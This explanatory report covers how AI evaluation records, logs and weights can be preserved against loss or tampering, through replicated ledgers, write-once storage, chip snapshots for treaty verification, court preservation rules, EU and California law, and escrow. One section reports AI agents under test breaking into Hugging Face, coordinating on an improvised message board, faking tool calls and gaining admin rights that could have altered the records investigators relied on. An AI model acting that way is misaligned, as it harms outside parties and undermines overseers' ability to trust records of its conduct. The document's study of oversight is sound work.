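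In CCF, an entry is committed once a majority of nodes have both the entry and a later signature that covers the whole ledger up to that point. A five-node service can keep running after two nodes crash, and it can add new nodes to restore its tolerance for crashes. A crashed node has to rejoin as a new node rather than resume from its own disk, which might hold an old copy of the ledger. CCF replies to a user as soon as it has processed a request, before other nodes have copied the entry, so an audit program should check that the entry is committed before releasing the score.

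If most of the nodes fail at once, the members of the group can recover the service on new machines from a single surviving copy of the ledger. The ledger contains an encrypted copy of its own decryption key, and CCF splits the key that decrypts this copy into shares, one for each recovery member. Microsoft explains that the ledger also holds these shares, each encrypted so that only one member can decrypt it. Each member therefore needs to keep only a private key.

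1. The operators collect the surviving ledgers and start a new node from one of them. In Microsoft's example, one copy ends at signed entry 243 and another at 203, so they choose the first. The guide Microsoft's *Disaster Recovery* advises them to copy all the files before they begin.
2. The members check the new service and vote to accept it.
3. Enough members submit their shares, and the new service reconstructs the key inside a TEE and decrypts the private entries.

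Recovery in CCF is close to what the audit needs, because it depends on one copy of the ledger and a few cooperative people, and works even if the original machines are gone. It may still lose committed entries if the surviving copy is out of date. The recovered service has a new cryptographic identity, so users can see that a recovery took place. CCF also issues signed receipts, and an auditor who kept the receipt for a missing entry could prove that the entry had once been in the ledger.

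Microsoft's *Data Persistence* states that CCF can't formally guarantee that data will last, because the code that writes to the disk runs outside the enclave and an attacker may control it. Durability depends on the operator keeping enough healthy nodes and making regular backups. Howard and colleagues don't trust the operators to protect the data's secrecy or integrity, but they assume that the operators won't deliberately attack the service's availability.

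The choice of operators is therefore critical. CCF allows several organisations to run nodes, so the auditor and the regulator could each run one, or at least save the encrypted ledger files every day. If one cloud company runs all the nodes and stores all the files, the members can't use their key shares to recover the ledger after the company deletes it. Under the default rules, a strict majority of members can change the program, the membership and the number of shares needed for recovery, so the developer's allies shouldn't hold most of the votes.

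### Write-once storage

Cloud companies also sell storage, often called "object lock", that prevents a file from being deleted before a chosen date. Under the strictest setting, even the customer's chief administrator can't move the date earlier. Looser settings let an administrator with special permission override the lock. An auditor who needs the record for two years would choose the strictest setting and a date somewhat more than two years away.

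A lock of this kind restricts the customer, the customer's employees and anyone who steals their passwords, but it doesn't physically restrict the storage company, whose software enforces the lock and whose staff control the disks. It also won't protect a file from fire, and the company may delete everything in an account that the customer closes or stops paying for.

The value of a lock therefore depends on who runs the storage. If the developer runs its own, it can change the lock setting. If the developer rents locked storage from an independent company, it can't delete a bad result on its own. The auditor gains little by buying locked storage from the same host that ran the test, because the host is the party the auditor is worried about. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage with a hash chain sufficient for a company's internal audits, where the main danger is an employee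 rewriting the log.

Another option is a physical drive that can't overwrite what it has stored. Ahmad and colleagues tested a write-once USB drive, which took 128 milliseconds to save a megabyte of log entries, compared with 6 milliseconds for HardLog's device. Someone has to replace these drives when they are full, and an owner can throw them away. A remote reader also has to get the data through the computer the drive is attached to, with no proof that it came from the drive.

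### How much to copy

An audit record is small enough to store in many copies. Bindschaedler and colleagues' logging system adds 512 bytes per event, or about half a megabyte for the audit's 1,000 entries. The 500 answers, at 250 tokens each, add roughly another half a megabyte of text. Ten full copies would take up only about 10 megabytes, so erasure coding would save too little space to justify the added complexity.

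Weights are much larger, but storing them is still fairly cheap. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, one copy of a 1,000-gigabyte model would cost $480 for two years. The developer is more likely to object to the risk of theft, because the weights are its most valuable secret and every copy is another target. A sensible compromise is to store one encrypted copy of the tested version outside the host's control, split its key among several parties, and give everyone involved the hash of the weights. If the outside copy is lost, the hash can still identify the tested model.

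| Artifact | Approximate size | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, hashes and signed report | Kilobytes | Plain copies with every party |
| Transcripts | A few megabytes | Encrypted full copies with three or more holders, and a split key |
| Two years of logs from a busy machine | Up to 730 gigabytes | Encrypted pieces with five holders, any three of which suffice |
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 1,000 gigabytes | One encrypted outside copy with a split key, and hashes held widely |

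The figure for logs comes from Ahmad and colleagues' estimate that a company computer produces up to a gigabyte a day. At that size, coding saves nearly 1,000 gigabytes compared with three full copies.

### Leaks and lawful erasure

More copies also mean more chances of a leak. Encryption greatly reduces this risk, but if the key leaks, anyone with a copy can read the record. The auditor can't fix this by encrypting the record again with a new key, because the old copies still exist. The transcripts may be dangerous, since the 37 failures could include working instructions for a weapon. This is a good reason to choose the holders carefully, split the key, and keep the material that needs secrecy separate from the scores and hashes that don't. But because the host has the strongest interest in losing the record, the risk of a leak is a weak reason to leave the only copy there.

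Erasure is a harder problem, because an agent's log may contain customers' names and messages, which a customer may have a legal right to have deleted. The auditor can't be sure that five holders in three countries have all deleted their copies, and write-once storage prevents them from doing so before the retention period ends. The usual answer is to delete the encryption key, which makes every copy unreadable at once, including those in write-once storage, though whether this counts as erasure is a legal question.

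To erase one conversation and keep the others, the auditor needs a separate key for each. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system calculates its separate keys from one master secret so that an auditor can open a few events without seeing the rest. Deleting one of those keys doesn't erase the conversation while the master secret exists, because anyone who has the secret can calculate the key again. The program should instead generate each key at random. The hash of the deleted conversation can stay in the log, so the signatures on the rest of the record remain valid. If a conversation is short enough to guess, someone could test guesses against its hash. To prevent this, the program should mix a random number into the hash when creating it, then delete that number along with the key.

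Splitting the keys makes deletion slower and less certain. With five shares, any three of which recover a key, at least three holders have to destroy their shares before the key is unrecoverable. Nobody can verify that they have, since a holder may have kept a backup.

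## What can law and contract do when the host must be relied on?

Sometimes nobody outside the host has a copy of a record. The most likely example is the tested model's weights, because a developer may consider even an encrypted outside copy too great a risk. Other data is too large or expensive to copy. A regulator who has only the hash then depends on the party that holds the data, and the only way to influence that party is to penalize it for losing or withholding the record.

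If a party accepted the duty to keep a record and can't produce it, the failure usually counts against that party. In the strong form of this rule, called an adverse inference, a court assumes that the missing evidence would have been unfavourable to the party that lost it. A published commitment makes the rule easier to apply, because it proves that the record existed and exposes any substitute. In the audit, a regulator might ask for the weights to check whether the developer released the model that the auditor tested. If the developer couldn't produce weights that match the hash, the regulator would assume that it had released a different model.

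### Shavit's snapshots

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) applies this rule to training large models. Its proposal would let a government check that a company or another country is obeying agreed limits on training, without seeing its weights or data.

1. At random moments, firmware on an AI chip freezes the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. If the timing were predictable, the developer could swap in different weights just beforehand.
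2. The chip sends this snapshot, $\omega$, to the developer's own storage. The firmware computes $h = \mathrm{Hash}(\omega)$ and keeps the hash in chip memory that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, it signs the hash and sends it to a server the inspectors trust, and the chip waits for an acknowledgement before it resumes work.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, containing the settings, the data in order and regular checkpoints of the weights.
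4. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, read the hashes and ask for the matching snapshots and transcripts.
5. On a separate cluster that both sides trust, they rerun short stretches of the training to check that the transcript really leads to the snapshot.

The developer stores all the large and secret data, and the inspectors need only the hashes. Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

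A small number of inspections can be enough. Shavit estimates that if a developer with 100,000 chips secretly used about 4,000 of them for a year to train a trillion-parameter model, inspecting about 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of finding one with an incriminating hash. This assumes that each chip takes a snapshot about every ten days.

Step 5 is the least developed. Researchers have fooled earlier methods of checking training transcripts, and Shavit leaves a reliable method to future work. A developer might therefore present the right snapshot with a false training history.

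Shavit also expects most tampering with a chip to leave damage an inspector would notice. But the TEE.fail attack, published later, used interposers an owner might be able to remove before an inspection. This matters most if the AI chip relies on the CPU next to it for attestation, which Shavit allows as a fallback.

Later work depends less on any single chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. Many of these technologies don't exist yet. Under such a system, when a developer says that a disk failed, inspectors would have other evidence to consider, including accounts from the developer's employees.

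### Accidents and false alarms

A developer with 100,000 chips would store about 3.65 million snapshots a year at Shavit's rate, and some would disappear without any wrongdoing. Suppose honest storage loses one in 1,000. Inspectors who visit 60 chips and ask for three recent snapshots from each would find at least one missing with a probability of

$$1 - 0.999^{180} \approx 16.5\%$$

If inspectors treated any missing snapshot as proof of guilt, they would falsely accuse an honest developer about once every six years. Requiring three missing snapshots would cut the chance of a false accusation to below 0.1% a year. Inspectors would still probably catch a developer that deleted every snapshot from the secret run, because each chip from that run would be missing all three, and they would have about a 91% chance ($1 - 0.96^{60}$) of inspecting at least one such chip.

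These figures assume that losses are independent, but a fire like the one in Daejeon could destroy thousands of snapshots at once. In the rare case that a developer loses many chips, Shavit proposes investigating whether the developer is lying. The same approach would suit a storage failure. The agreement could also require snapshots to be stored at two sites, so that one fire wouldn't excuse their loss.

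### A host that prefers the penalty

Shavit assumes a developer that will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply. A developer with a very damaging record might rather look guilty than hand it over.

Suppose five developers had 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 failures in their audits, and each holds the only copy of its record. If the regulator treats a missing record as an average one, with 25 failures, the two worst developers gain by withholding theirs. The regulator may then notice that only bad records go missing and assume 40 failures, the average of the two. The developer with 35 now does better by releasing its record. Only the developer with 45 gains nothing by releasing its record, so the regulator can assume that a missing record means 45.

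Accidental losses weaken this pressure. If each record has a 20% chance of being lost by accident, developers with missing records average about 34 failures, so the developer with 35 again looks slightly better by withholding its record. If the chance is 5%, the average is about 41, and only the worst developer withholds. More reliable storage therefore strengthens the rule, because an accident becomes a less believable excuse.

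The worst developer may withhold its record whatever the regulator assumes about it. The transcripts might show that its managers knew about the danger and released the model anyway, which could be much worse for them than a presumed 45 failures. If disclosure would cost $D$, and withholding leads to a penalty $P$ with probability $q$, withholding pays whenever

$$D > qP$$

A fixed fine is unlikely to deter a large company. Refusing permission to sell the model would be a stronger penalty, because the developer would lose the income it was trying to protect. Even that penalty may not be available between countries, since a government can leave the agreement.

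### Rule 37(e) in the United States

American federal courts use a cautious version of the adverse inference. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in its present form since December 2015, covers lost electronic information. Under it, a court works through the following questions.

1. Did the party have a duty to preserve the information because a lawsuit had begun or was foreseeable?
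2. Did the party lose it by failing to take reasonable steps?
3. Is it impossible to restore or replace the information from another source?
4. Did the loss harm the other side? If so, the court may order measures that repair the harm, but no more than that.
5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the information? Only then may the court presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury to presume this, or decide the whole case against the party.

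*The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement* (Allman, 2024) describes the rule as a single, uniform standard. Before 2015, federal appeals courts disagreed on the standard, and the one that covers New York allowed an adverse inference for negligence alone. According to the drafting committee's note, reproduced by the e-Discovery Team, companies were spending too much on keeping data because they feared severe sanctions.

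Under this rule, a developer that carelessly lost the audit record could avoid the presumption. An anchored hash wouldn't prevent this, because it can't show intent. The duty may also start too late. If the developer's systems deleted the transcripts after a month, before anyone expected a lawsuit, the rule wouldn't apply.

It also doesn't apply to a record that the developer still has. A judge can order the developer to produce that record and, if the developer disobeys, can treat the disputed fact as proven under another part of Rule 37. But both provisions apply mainly to the parties to a lawsuit, and a cloud company that only stored the record usually isn't a party.

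### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

A court can also order a company to stop deleting data. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had copied Times articles to train models and that ChatGPT reproduced them. Users' conversations were therefore possible evidence, but OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days after a user deleted it.

In January 2025, the Times and other news organisations asked the court to make OpenAI keep its logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused a blanket order and asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the deleted conversations. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said that it would preserve them without an order. On 13 May, Wang ordered it to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI*).

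OpenAI (2025) objected the next day that this would force it to disregard legal, contractual and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people. Wang declined to reconsider, and in June the district judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in place. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he reasoned some users might want to delete conversations because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

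The privacy objection was serious because the order affected a huge number of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) told them that the company would keep the data in a separate system, open only to a small, audited legal and security team. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise. It also did not cover business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stored their conversations. A developer could therefore avoid such an order by storing nothing, unless another law requires it to make a record.

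OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. Under the agreement, it still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). It also had to continue preserving output from certain accounts that both sides had chosen.

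The two sides still disagree about whether OpenAI obeyed the preservation order. In a July motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI had deleted billions of conversations since the lawsuit began and compressed tens of billions more, which made them unsearchable. The court had ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations. According to the motion, OpenAI had to replace over a million of them because it had deleted the originals while the preservation order was in force. It replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. The first version of the sample also contained 19 billion redactions, and Wang called it unusable.

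These are one side's claims. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI denied breaking the order or misrepresenting its ability to search the logs. The News Plaintiffs want the court to find that the logs contain, or would have contained, substantial copying of their articles, and to forbid OpenAI from arguing otherwise. The court would then be drawing an adverse inference about records that nobody can now read. Much of the plaintiffs' evidence about the deletions comes from OpenAI's answers and testimony, so even estimates of how much was lost depend on the company's account.

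A duty to keep audit transcripts should also require the developer to keep them searchable and to keep the decryption key. Otherwise, the developer could meet the duty by storing a compressed or encrypted archive that the reader can't use.

### Laws that require records in advance

A preservation order comes only after a dispute has begun. The EU's AI Act sets duties that apply before any dispute for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices.

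| Provision | Who must act | Duty | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The provider, who develops the system or has it developed | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| Article 18 | The provider | Keep technical documentation available to the authorities | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| Article 19 | The provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months |
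| Article 26(6) | The deployer, who uses the system | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months |

Operating logs need only be kept for six months, so a regulator who arrives after two years might find none, although other laws can require a longer period. Test results are better protected, because the technical documentation must be kept for ten years and must include test logs and signed, dated test reports. Article 18 also requires each EU country to provide for access to the documents if a provider goes bankrupt. A company that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but none of the four provisions requires a copy outside the company.

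These duties don't apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the rules on high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A general-purpose model, like the one in the audit, isn't automatically a high-risk system. Article 53 separately requires its developer to document how it tested the model and what it found, but doesn't set a period for keeping the transcripts.

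California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, is weaker on this point. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. If they redact a published document, they must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law does not generally require them to keep test transcripts, and its penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, which a large developer could easily afford. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for others to repeat them, for as long as the model was in use plus five years. New York later rewrote the law along California's lines, and the new version appears to have dropped this requirement.

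### Who supplied the records after the Hugging Face attack

An investigator without a right to the records depends on the cooperation of the company that holds them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually clear about where its evidence came from.

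OpenAI supplied the investigators' two main sources. One was a dump of about 1.2 million entries from a "message board" that the agents had improvised in OpenAI's software, and the other was about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators could ask for more data but couldn't retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

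For the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. METR then tested the new set for gaps by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. The result suggested that the agents in the set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

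This was a good check, but it compared one set of OpenAI's records with another. It could reveal transcripts missing from a collection assembled in good faith, but not events that had been carefully removed from both sets. METR saw no sign of such a removal, and OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. Hugging Face provided some outside confirmation, since the time it reported cutting off the agents matched the transcripts.

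The agents may have affected the records too. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had faked, apparently as small experiments, and many transcripts lacked some activity because the agents' containers had been reset. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI collected the message-board dump, the agents had gained administrator rights that would have made it fairly easy to delete messages. METR considered a significant alteration unlikely but couldn't rule it out. Hourly commitments sent to an outside party would have let the investigators check this.

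OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. It also admits that, while drafting, it considered that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a thorough investigation needs, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run every model involved.

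### Uptime credits, exit clauses and escrow

The auditor can also put duties into a contract, but cloud companies' standard terms offer little protection for a record. Their main promise is usually about uptime, the share of time that the service works. If uptime falls short, the customer gets a credit, typically 10% of the monthly bill below 99.9% uptime, 25% below 99%, and 100% below 95%.

The credit for a small file is worth almost nothing. It can't exceed the month's storage fee, which for 10 megabytes of audit records is about a fiftieth of a cent at the two cents per gigabyte per month assumed earlier. For a terabyte of weights, the credit would be at most $20. A deleted file may not even count as downtime, because a server that correctly returns "not found" is working.

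An exit clause requires the company to return the customer's data when the contract ends, often within about 30 days, after which the company deletes its own copy. This helps an auditor who wants to change providers, but the company can't return a file it has already lost. An auditor who misses the deadline can also lose the data.

In an escrow agreement, a neutral company holds a deposit and releases it when a stated event occurs. Software customers use escrow to get a program's source code if its maker goes bankrupt. For the audit, the agreement could require the escrow company to release the record if the host fails to produce it within ten days of a regulator's request.

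| Term | What the customer pays for | Can it restore a lost record? |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime credit | A discount after an outage | No |
| Exit clause | Return of the data when the contract ends | Only if the host still has it |
| Escrow | A deposit with a neutral company | Yes, if the deposit is complete and readable |

The auditor should check an escrow deposit when the developer makes it, by comparing its hash with the one in the signed result and by opening a test file. The escrow agreement also has to define the release event so that the host can't block the release, for instance by disputing whether the record is missing.

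Escrow works because it creates an outside copy, but a secretive developer won't allow one. One possible compromise is for the escrow company to hold the encrypted weights while only the developer keeps the key. The escrow company can't read the weights, and the developer can still withhold them by refusing to hand over the key. But the developer would find it much harder to blame an accident. A terabyte of weights might plausibly be lost in a fire, but a 32-byte key fits on a slip of paper, and the developer could keep copies in several safes. If it claimed to have lost every copy, a regulator would have good reason to assume it had withheld or destroyed the key deliberately.
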